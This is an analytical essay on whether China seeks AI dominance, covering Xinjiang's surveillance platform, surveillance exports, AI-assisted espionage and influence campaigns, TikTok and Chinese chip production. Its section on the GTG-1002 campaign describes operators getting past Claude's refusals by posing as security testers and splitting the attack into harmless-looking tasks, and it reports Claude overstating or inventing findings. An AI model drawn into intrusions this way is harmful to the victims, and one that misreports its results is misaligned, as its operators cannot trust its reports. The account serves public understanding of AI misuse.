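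He finds three phases. After the Tiananmen massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, the Party feared the United States and quietly blunted American power in Asia. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began to build a regional order of its own. Since about 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Trump, the Party has tried to displace American leadership worldwide, with 2049 as the target date.

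Some of Doshi's best evidence is what the Chinese navy bought. In the first phase it concentrated on submarines, mines and missiles, which could keep American ships away, and put off buying the aircraft carriers needed to project power. It turned to carriers in earnest after 2008, as his theory predicts. He also tracks the leadership's use of the slogan "great changes unseen in a century", which he reads as meaning that American power is declining and China has an opening. Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July 2026. The plan also includes AI, one of the technologies in which Beijing wants to take the lead from the United States.

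In "What Does China Want?" (International Security, 2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan conclude almost the opposite, that the leadership looks inward and worries most about the stability of its rule. They find that its foreign aims are old, openly stated and limited to borders, sovereignty and trade, and that most of its disputes concern places it considers part of China, such as Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. They draw on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, and examine how Chinese writers and leaders use "struggle", "the rise of the East and decline of the West", and the assurance that China has no intention of replacing the United States.

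Each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. Doshi chooses the passages that matter, and a scholar looking for a strategy in forty years of Party prose will probably find one. Counting phrases across thousands of texts guards against this selection, but it gives weight to things the Party would say under any strategy. A government that intended to replace the United States would deny it just as often as one that didn't. Doshi's comparison of the texts with China's conduct is a better safeguard against that problem. But a richer country with more trade to protect would also buy aircraft carriers, whether or not it wanted to push the Americans out.

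The history of China's AI policy partly supports Kang and colleagues. Singer and Sheehan find that since 2017 the Party has alternated between prioritizing growth and prioritizing control. When it thought China was behind, it loosened the rules so that companies could catch up. When it felt strong, between 2020 and 2022, it cracked down on its own technology industry. It stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and required companies to use their recommendation algorithms to promote socialist values. So the Party used a period of technological confidence mainly to increase its control at home. It thought it had little to lose, because many officials believed China had already caught up in AI. The release of ChatGPT proved them wrong within months, and regulators softened their next set of rules.

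Neither work supports global dominance in the full sense. If China succeeds, Doshi expects it to dominate its own region and have partial hegemony over much of the developing world, which would leave the United States, and probably Europe, able to refuse its demands. Kang and colleagues do not rule out regional dominance. They include Taiwan among China's limited aims, and a China that could take Taiwan against American opposition would have regional dominance, even if Beijing considered its claim to the island modest.

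### Seeking dominance out of fear

Even if Kang and colleagues are right that the Party wants only to stay in power, it might still try to dominate others if it believed it could not be safe otherwise. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that any great power is safest when it is much stronger than its rivals, because states can never be sure of each other's intentions. He thought that oceans made global hegemony practically impossible and that a state should settle for dominating its own region. A decisive lead in AI, if one is possible, might remove that limit.

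The argument applies to Beijing only if the Party holds three beliefs. The first is that foreign AI threatens its rule, which Chen has said in a published article. Drawing on the Guardian, Dima (2026) reports in *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the article shows Beijing treating foreign models as an active threat. The second belief is that Washington would use a lead in AI against China. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes a growing sense among Chinese leaders that the United States means to win a decisive advantage through AGI and use it. He thinks they probably see falling behind as an "existential threat". Historical memory adds to this fear. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, traces Chinese attitudes to AI partly to the role science played in rescuing the country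 from foreign aggression and internal collapse.

There is little public evidence that Chinese leaders hold the third belief, that matching the Americans is not enough. If leads in AI grow by themselves, parity is unstable and only the leader is safe. Amodei makes this argument for an American lead, so Chinese leaders could make it for a Chinese one without wanting to rule the world. But most of what Chen proposes is defensive: monitoring, early warning, tighter law and Chinese-made chips. Defence may also be enough, because China already blocks most foreign chatbots and has nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

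An earlier article leaves more room for doubt. In April 2026, Chen (2026) wrote about combining security with economic growth in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, highlights his call for security work to move from reacting to threats towards "proactive shaping", which it takes to mean that Beijing will keep building leverage over others. But Chen may only want to deal with trouble before it reaches China.

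Many facts cited in this debate fit every view of the Party's motives. China would build its own chips whether it wanted to displace the United States or only to survive American sanctions. Better evidence would come from situations in which the motives lead to different choices.

One such situation is a reduction in the threat. If Washington relaxed its controls for several years and accepted limits on its own military AI that Chinese inspectors could check, a frightened party should slow its efforts to get ahead, while a party that wanted to displace the United States would take the concessions and carry on. The easing of chip sales that began in January 2026 was too limited to test this, because it was narrow and officials still decided on the sales case by case. The Chinese foreign ministry's dismissal of Amodei's September proposal to slow AI development is also weak evidence, since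 Amodei wanted to keep the chip controls and keep China behind. According to the Tsinghua collection, the two governments agreed in May 2026 to open official talks on AI. An offer in those talks that bound both sides equally would be a much better test, particularly if it required Beijing to give up something in which it was ahead.

How China treats countries that pose no threat to it is another test of what the Party wants. Fear can explain spying on American laboratories and pressure on Taiwan, which the Party regards as its own territory, but it cannot easily explain an attempt to choose the government of a distant state that has no quarrel with China and no American bases. If Beijing used AI for that while it was still behind, Doshi's reading would be much stronger. If it refrained even after taking a clear lead, that would suggest Kang and colleagues are right. A party that sought dominance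 out of fear would probably first target the states able to build a rival system and leave the rest alone.

The published texts are evidence that the Party wants to lead in AI, strongly wants to be free of American suppliers and constantly worries about its hold on China. They offer some evidence that it seeks regional dominance, through Taiwan, and very little that it seeks global dominance as a goal in itself. Internal papers could show its motives more directly, especially those in which officials justify the cost of computing power to Xi.

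## Xinjiang's surveillance system and what it shows about aims abroad

The Party's conduct is easier to document than its motives. Amodei and Anthropic both cite Xinjiang, where the authorities began the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in late 2016. These groups number about 13 million people, and credible estimates put up to one million of them in "political education" camps, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

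Much of the surveillance ran through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system supplied by a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to connect to the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. They had no password and never connected to the police servers, so their analysis shows what instructions officials received through the app, but much less about how the central system made its decisions.

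### How the platform worked

The platform gathered information about everyone in the region and attached it to each person's national identity number. Some of it came from street cameras, including some with facial recognition, and from devices that logged nearby phones and computers. Drivers had to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol. At some checkpoints, "data doors" secretly collected identifying codes from the phones of people walking through. The platform also drew on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries.

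Officials typed in the rest, often during home visits. The app's forms had fields for a person's height, blood type, car colour, political affiliation, religious status and activities abroad. Officials also had to note whether the person belonged to any of 36 "person types" that the authorities considered a problem.

The platform then flagged anything it had been set to treat as abnormal. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to run on simple conditional rules. For example, it sent an alert if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. It did the same when someone used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "too long", left their home district without permission, or had a phone that dropped off the network. Officials also had orders to investigate people whose relatives had obtained a new phone number.

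Each alert reached an official as an "investigative mission". If the alert was for high electricity use, the official visited the home and chose an explanation from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The official then recorded whether the police should look further. When a wanted person passed a checkpoint, the app gave one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest the person immediately.

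The consequences ranged from a ban on leaving the district to detention in a camp. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and asked for proof that it had come with the phone. She sent a receipt, and the authorities took him to a camp soon afterwards.

Most of the behaviour that set off alerts, including using WhatsApp, was not a crime. The Chinese government described the campaign as counter-terrorism, and there had been attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in the regional capital. But Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information about genuine terrorism did not seem to be a central goal of the system.

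The surveillance system took a great deal of labour. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, or about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region. The app scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks, and as part of the wider campaign, the authorities detained officials whose loyalty was in doubt.

Anthropic argues that technology in Xinjiang enabled repression "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". That is plausible for tracking millions of phones and cars, but people still did most of the questioning, judging and arresting. Xinjiang in 2018 therefore shows how far the Party was willing to go when repression still took so much human labor, but it is a poor example of automated repression.

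### What language models can take over

A language model could do some of the work that tired those officials, such as reading and translating private messages, summarising files and suggesting whom to visit next. The Party's leaders have shown interest in such uses. The Politburo held a study session on governing the internet on 28 November 2025, and according to the European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*, the leadership has overcome its earlier hesitation about AI as a tool of control.

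*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, examines how the state now uses these systems. Earlier research had concentrated on text, so ASPI showed Chinese models 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found controls on images at several layers of the systems. It also found AI throughout criminal justice, from policing and mass surveillance to "smart courts". The OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025), a summary of press coverage, mentions software that helps with sentencing recommendations.

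Ryan later went further in Inter Press Service's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), accusing the state of using AI to change what people believe is real. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, states in *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025) that it supported ASPI's work. That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though other researchers can repeat a test with images.

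In its October 2025 report on the misuse of its models, OpenAI described a user with apparent links to a Chinese government body who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a surveillance tool. The tool would compare the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records, much as the Xinjiang platform already did. A draft proposal doesn't show that anyone built the tool, but it suggests that officials, or contractors hoping to sell to them, saw language models as a natural addition to the older system.

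### Whether facial recognition reduces protest

A state can spend heavily on surveillance that does not work. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, is the best test of whether China's surveillance works. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. From these records, it identifies the contracts that local police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies.

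They first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the software purchases, so the economists isolated the unrest they could trace to the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether a protest happens nearby, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. Measured this way, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

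It was harder to measure whether the purchases reduced protest, because the police buy more where they expect trouble, which would distort a simple comparison. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how strongly unrest responded to weather that favours it. In prefectures where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, the response was about a quarter weaker. It was weaker by half or more where they had accumulated both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

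The reduction of a quarter is the less certain result. It is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the analysis, but more clearly significant when the economists control for local income, population and government revenue together. Police purchases are not close to random, as the weather is, and a contract does not show how the police used the software. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 per cent of the security contracts in Xinjiang, so its results apply more to ordinary policing in the rest of China than to Xinjiang, the harshest case. The economists do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

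They also found that the companies benefited. Two years after winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software than it otherwise would have, including more products for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, lists 1,636 of these export deals between 2008 and 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025) quotes a summary of ASPI's report that also calls China the largest exporter.

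Many of the deals are for "safe city" or "smart city" systems, which typically connect street cameras to a police command centre. For example, Huawei sold one to Laos in 2015. China had 158 deals of this kind and Germany, the next largest exporter, had 124, so Chinese companies lead this market but do not control it.

China differs more in who its customers are. About half of its deals go to mature democracies and the rest to autocracies and weak democracies, whereas about three-quarters of American deals go to mature democracies. Richer countries buy more technology of every kind, so the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced products. They found that surveillance AI was the only one China sold disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. American exports had no such bias. The main results hardly changed when the economists left the United States out of the comparison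 group, which matters because American companies might not disclose sales to unpleasant governments.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, while mature democracies were not. The study cites press reports from Uganda and Zambia that Huawei technicians had helped governments spy on political opponents, which is much more direct assistance than selling cameras.

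Most of these buyers already had weak or autocratic institutions, but their elections became less fair and less peaceful when they imported Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. In an essay on the trade data, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman describe the purchases and the decline as a "joint outcome" of a government's search for more control, and they decline to call the change an effect of the technology. Imports from the United States showed a similar pattern, though the estimate was less precise. There is also suggestive evidence that governments that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies later.

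Anthropic makes the stronger claim that Chinese exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent and have entrenched authoritarian rule. In ChinAI, Ding counters this with a passage by the internet governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller. They doubt that China can spread authoritarianism by exporting internet infrastructure, and they do not expect digital repression to increase under governments "that have not already embraced authoritarianism".

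Both claims can be true, because Anthropic is mainly writing about rulers who are already autocrats and Yoo and Mueller about governments that are not autocratic. If facial recognition reduces protest in China, it could plausibly do the same for a foreign autocrat with the cameras and trained staff to use it. The absence of any decline in mature democracies supports Yoo and Mueller, although they were writing about the internet, not police cameras. The effect on weak democracies is harder to judge. The trade study groups them with autocracies in its main comparisons, so it cannot settle whether Chinese technology turns them into autocracies.

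Even if Anthropic is right about entrenchment, the local ruler gets most of the power. A president who uses Huawei's cameras to stay in office does not have to obey Beijing. He might have to if Chinese technicians could switch the system off or copy its data, but that would require evidence about the particular contract. Commercial motives can also explain the sales without a political plan, since Chinese police paid companies to develop the products and the companies then looked for more customers.

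### From Xinjiang to people abroad

Anyone who cites Xinjiang as evidence that the Party threatens other countries has to show that the Party is willing to coerce people with AI, can do so at scale, and intends to do so to foreigners.

Xinjiang provides very strong evidence that the party-state is willing to use surveillance technology for repression. The authorities built a system that treated ordinary life as suspicious, and they detained people for lawful behaviour. ASPI's findings suggest that the use of AI for control has since spread and grown more sophisticated. Moral scruples are unlikely to stop the present leadership from using better tools in the same way.

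The evidence of ability is good but less complete. The Xinjiang platform covered a whole region, and the contract data suggest that facial recognition reduces unrest elsewhere in China. But the platform needed many officials to run it, and it may not have been connected to police systems in other provinces. When someone disappeared from its records, officials could choose "has left Xinjiang" as the explanation, whereas a connected system would presumably have already shown whether the person had left.

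Neither finding is much evidence of China's intentions towards foreigners, because the system depended on powers that the Chinese state has only at home. The state could require people to register phones in their own names, scan their cards at petrol stations and let officials into their houses, and it could send police to their doors when the system raised an alert. Beijing can steal or buy data about people in Canada or Kenya, but it cannot send 200,000 officials to question them.

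The Xinjiang authorities pressed members of the Turkic Muslim diaspora for their addresses, phone numbers and places of work or study, and their surveillance app had a form for foreign nationals entering Xinjiang. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor Western social media. The users said its purpose was to inform the Chinese authorities about protests over China. Such repression across borders can terrify people whose relatives still live under Chinese police control. But its main targets are people the Party already regards as its own subjects or as a danger to its rule, so Chinese hacking and propaganda abroad are more direct evidence of how the Party treats other foreigners.

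Beijing has had no opportunity to build a surveillance system like Xinjiang's abroad, so the absence of one does not show restraint. Taiwan is the most important place where it could gain that opportunity. If the PLA took the island, its 23 million people would come under Chinese police power, and the methods used in Xinjiang could help Beijing hold it. That would make regional dominance more durable, though these methods would not help the PLA cross the strait.

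History also gives little reason to infer ambition abroad from repression at home. Myanmar's generals have brutalized their own population without trying to dominate other countries, and nineteenth-century Britain ruled a quarter of the world while being fairly liberal at home. The type of autocracy may matter, and political scientists have studied whether personalist rulers fight more wars, but that research concerns how leaders make decisions, not surveillance.

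A rough calculation shows that Xinjiang's surveillance system should only slightly raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the Party seeks global dominance. Suppose the reader starts at 20 per cent. The reader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a party seeking global dominance would have built the system, and an 80 per cent chance that a party concerned only with staying in power would have built it. Learning about the system should then raise the estimate to about 22 per cent. A large increase would require a reason to think that a party concerned only with staying in power would probably not have built the system.

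### A check that could disappear

Supporters of the claim can accept all this and still consider Xinjiang important. A ruler who no longer depends on human enforcers is harder to remove at home and may also be freer to act abroad. A leader who starts a war has to worry about protests over casualties, unrest over shortages and police who sympathise with the crowd. If software can find the organisers early and machines can do much of the enforcement, the leader can take greater risks abroad, whatever the system was originally built for.

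There is some evidence that this has begun. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. A smaller force has fewer people who might refuse an order. The scoring of officials in Xinjiang also let superiors monitor the people carrying out the surveillance.

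Xinjiang's surveillance system is far from giving China a state that needs no one's cooperation. The platform created work for officials, and people still have to maintain the cameras, train the models and guard the data centres. However obedient the Chinese police became, other countries' armies would remain a check. Removing a restraint on a leader also does not give him a reason to attack anyone.

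But aims can change more quickly than institutions. If Xi or a successor became more ambitious, he could use whatever systems the Party had built to protect itself, and Chinese citizens would have less power to object. The argument therefore does not depend on knowing what the Party wants now, and it applies to any government that automates enforcement, including a democratic one.

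## AI in Chinese cyber and influence operations abroad

American AI companies have disclosed most of the known cases in which Chinese state bodies or their contractors used AI against foreigners. They can examine how people use their models, and when they find a spy or a propagandist, they ban the account and sometimes publish their findings.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, and banned the accounts involved. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful"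 of successful intrusions.

Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators posed as employees of security firms testing defences and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

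Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which outsiders cannot check. The estimate measures only the amount of work, and the small human share included the most important decisions.

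Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers objected to how little Anthropic published. Reports of this kind usually list indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attacking computers, so that other organisations can check whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic listed none, though it told CyberScoop that it had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray contrasts the report with a warning about Chinese espionage from American and allied agencies, which did include such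 details. Another researcher, in BleepingComputer, called the report "marketing guff". Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing defences detect them.

Anthropic itself says that the group relied mostly on open-source software, and it thought the campaign was new because it needed so few people, so the complaint about ordinary tools misses the main point. The complaint about missing evidence is stronger, especially about who the attackers were. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the company's "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but Anthropic has not published its reasons. It describes well-resourced professionals who chose targets of interest to an intelligence service and apparently passed their access on to other teams, a description that would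 fit the spies of a dozen countries.

Anthropic has since weakened one of these clues. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack, because criminals and lone activists now run similar campaigns. It also calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored". Anthropic may have good evidence in its account records, and China's long history of hacking makes the attribution plausible, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

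### Cases from 2026

The 2026 report covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and several of its cases come from China. One group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations and used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Such a supply is valuable in China, where rules may give the state early access to the flaws.

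Anthropic calls the Changsha group's work espionage but does not name a state sponsor. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Anthropic says the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims inside China, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

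In the cases with clearer links to the Chinese state, the targets are mostly people the Party already treats as enemies. One operator used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Anthropic believes a single office with an AI assistant now does work that once took many teams of analysts. A local state security bureau asked for the assembly point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

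Another operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. He offered money, and Claude translated the replies as they came in. He also looked for targets who still had family in Xinjiang. He could use those relatives as leverage only if police in China were willing to act against them, so the surveillance described in the previous section can also help put pressure on people abroad. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that he was a contractor for Chinese state security.

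### GoLaxy's claims about itself

The best-documented influence case concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of the company's internal papers, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. He studied them with Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist, and the two have since made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

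The leaked documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which collects social media posts, builds profiles of users and writes messages to suit them. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that GoLaxy claimed to have sifted 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users to find about 3,000 key figures. GoLaxy also claimed to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures.

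Some of this comes from sales material. GoLaxy apparently wrote the description of GoPro for senior officials at the Academy, so it had good reason to exaggerate. Most of the papers are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The newspaper could not establish whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and spread propaganda automatically. The Record calls the system "already operational", which the papers don't establish. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says more cautiously that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

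The evidence of GoLaxy's ties to the state is better. Former American officials told The New York Times that US intelligence had confirmed the company's work for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, and for internal security bodies. They had seen no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or doing any work on elections or Hong Kong, and called itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise". It began removing references to its government work from its website after the newspaper contacted it.

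Contractors like GoLaxy are a normal part of the Chinese system. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes private firms as built into the Party's censorship, surveillance and propaganda because the state's own offices could not handle the volume of work. Beijing can therefore benefit from an operation without having ordered every part of it, and what a company boasts about may not be something the government planned.

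GoLaxy's visible results were unimpressive. During the pandemic it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, but public anger still forced Beijing to abandon the policy. In December 2023 it recommended messages to use against Taiwan's ruling party, which Beijing regards as pro-independence. A month later the party kept the presidency but lost its legislative majority. Experts disagree about whether GoLaxy had any effect. ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) judged that Chinese influence operations as a whole probably had minimal impact on that election.

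### How far the posts travelled

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, whom it links to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the chatbot to polish his unit's status reports. The reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Party, with 300 operators in his province alone and similar teams elsewhere. In one update, he wrote that his unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or about 0.3 per cent, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

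In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later he returned with a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching videos on YouTube, none with more than four views, and the most popular meme it found had 108 views.

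Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes someone, apparently a Chinese official, who replied that they were "not familiar" with the matter and did "not see any basis" for it.

Later campaigns did no better. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that attacked American data centres for raising electricity bills and criticised President Trump's tariffs. Neither group gained much genuine attention. OpenAI has an interest in presenting such criticism as foreign, because it builds data centres and was a target of the second group, but its report plays down the campaigns' effect.

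These operations probably failed because finding an audience is harder than writing posts. OpenAI found that a Russian network called Rybar had generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and traced six of them to accounts on X. One was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views, while another got 57. AI makes text easy to produce, but platforms keep deleting accounts that try to fake an audience.

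Low view counts are a poor measure of harassment, though, because a message meant to frighten someone can work even if only that person sees it. The user in the Takaichi case also described forged American court papers, a fake obituary for a living dissident, and operators who posed as US immigration officials to frighten another dissident. OpenAI matched some of these claims to material online, including the one about the obituary, but could not check those about offline intimidation.

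### TikTok

TikTok already has the audience that these operators lack. Amodei mentions it as a possible channel for Chinese propaganda because ByteDance, the Chinese company that created it, could promote or bury a subject by changing the app's recommendation algorithm, without posting anything itself.

There is some evidence that TikTok has suppressed content that Beijing dislikes. In 2019 the Guardian published internal rules that told TikTok's moderators to suppress videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. ByteDance said it had already withdrawn the rules. In 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online manipulation, compared hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Instagram had about twice as many posts as TikTok on popular subjects such as Taylor Swift, but many times more on subjects that Beijing dislikes.

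The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out a serious flaw in that comparison. Instagram is years older, so it had collected posts about Tibet and Hong Kong before most people had heard of TikTok. Researchers at the Network Contagion Research Institute then tried a better method, opening new accounts posing as American teenagers and searching for the same sensitive terms on several platforms. TikTok showed less material critical of the Party, even though its users liked such videos more than favourable ones. This suggests that something other than popularity shaped the results, but the cause could have been an order from Beijing, a company avoiding trouble or a flood of pro-Party videos from other accounts.

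When the American government defended the 2024 law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, it told a federal appeals court that ByteDance had censored content outside China at Beijing's request. It also conceded that it had no specific intelligence that Beijing had forced TikTok to manipulate content in the United States. TikTok denies manipulating content for Beijing. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the data TikTok collects, without relying on the government's argument about content manipulation.

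In January 2026 a new joint venture took over data, moderation and the algorithm for TikTok's American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15 per cent, and ByteDance keeps just under 20 per cent. The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data. Beijing would now find it much harder to steer what Americans see. ByteDance still runs the app in most other countries, where the same suspicion of steering applies and the evidence for it is no better.

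### The ordinary espionage of large states

These cases show that people working for the Chinese state use AI to spy on foreigners and to try to influence them. People working for other states do the same. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian operator who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. His AI agents rebuilt his malware automatically whenever a security product detected it. The nine influence operations in the report came from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions, and none came from China.

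The United States also runs cyber and influence operations abroad. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed American surveillance worldwide, including of allied leaders. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had used fake accounts in the Philippines to discredit China's Covid vaccine. In 2022, Stanford researchers and the analysis company Graphika found that most posts from a network of pro-Western fake accounts had received only a handful of likes or shares, as did most posts from Chinese networks. Any American agencies that use AI for such work are unlikely to appear in reports by OpenAI or Anthropic, because those reports cover customers the companies have banned.

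A state that fears its rivals is as likely to spy on them as one that wants to dominate them, so the GTG-1002 spying campaign is only weak evidence about China's aims. AI models with stronger cyber capabilities could shift the balance of power between states, but that would be true whoever owned them.

The activity of a hacking group that American agencies call Volt Typhoon is harder to explain as ordinary spying, although it has no known connection with AI. In 2024 the agencies said the group worked for the Chinese state and had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing called the story an American invention. If the agencies are right, China would most likely use this access in a war over Taiwan, so the case is evidence of regional ambitions. The United States has reportedly planted code in Russia's power grid for a similar purpose.

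An attempt to choose the government of a distant, unthreatening country would be better evidence of wider ambitions, but the closest match in these reports is Russian. Anthropic found an operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write daily radio propaganda supporting the country's president and attacking France, and who drew up employment contracts requiring loyalty to both the president and Russia. The Chinese influence cases concern Taiwan, Hong Kong, Japan, the United States and the Party's critics abroad. A similar Chinese operation could still exist undetected. The user in the Takaichi case reported that his province's teams were testing DeepSeek and other models on their own machines, where no American company can monitor them.

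## Huawei's Ascend chips and the size of the compute deficit

The provincial teams testing DeepSeek on their own machines need chips to run it, and a Chinese company needs far more to match the best American models. The shortage of chips is the main reason to doubt the third premise, that China can reach the frontier of AI or stay near it. Chinese companies import some chips legally, smuggle some and rent others abroad. Huawei, a telecommunications company in Shenzhen, designs most of the AI chips that China makes for itself and sells them under the name Ascend. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, now produces most of their processors.

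### Printing, defects and memory

An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and adjacent stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's weights and deliver them fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Manufacturers make each stack by thinning dies of DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers and phones, then piling them up and wiring them together vertically. Export controls make both logic dies and HBM hard for China to produce.

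Lithography machines print the circuits of a die onto a silicon wafer with light. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print very fine lines in one pass, but ASML is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC has to use older machines and print the densest layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. With this method, it can make chips of the 7-nanometre class or slightly beyond (the number names a generation and no longer measures anything on the chip). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's new Rubin chips with a process that fits 224 million in the same area.

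A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield, meaning the share of dies that work, is roughly e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, a die of 800 square millimetres, about the largest anyone can print, would have a yield of only 12 per cent.

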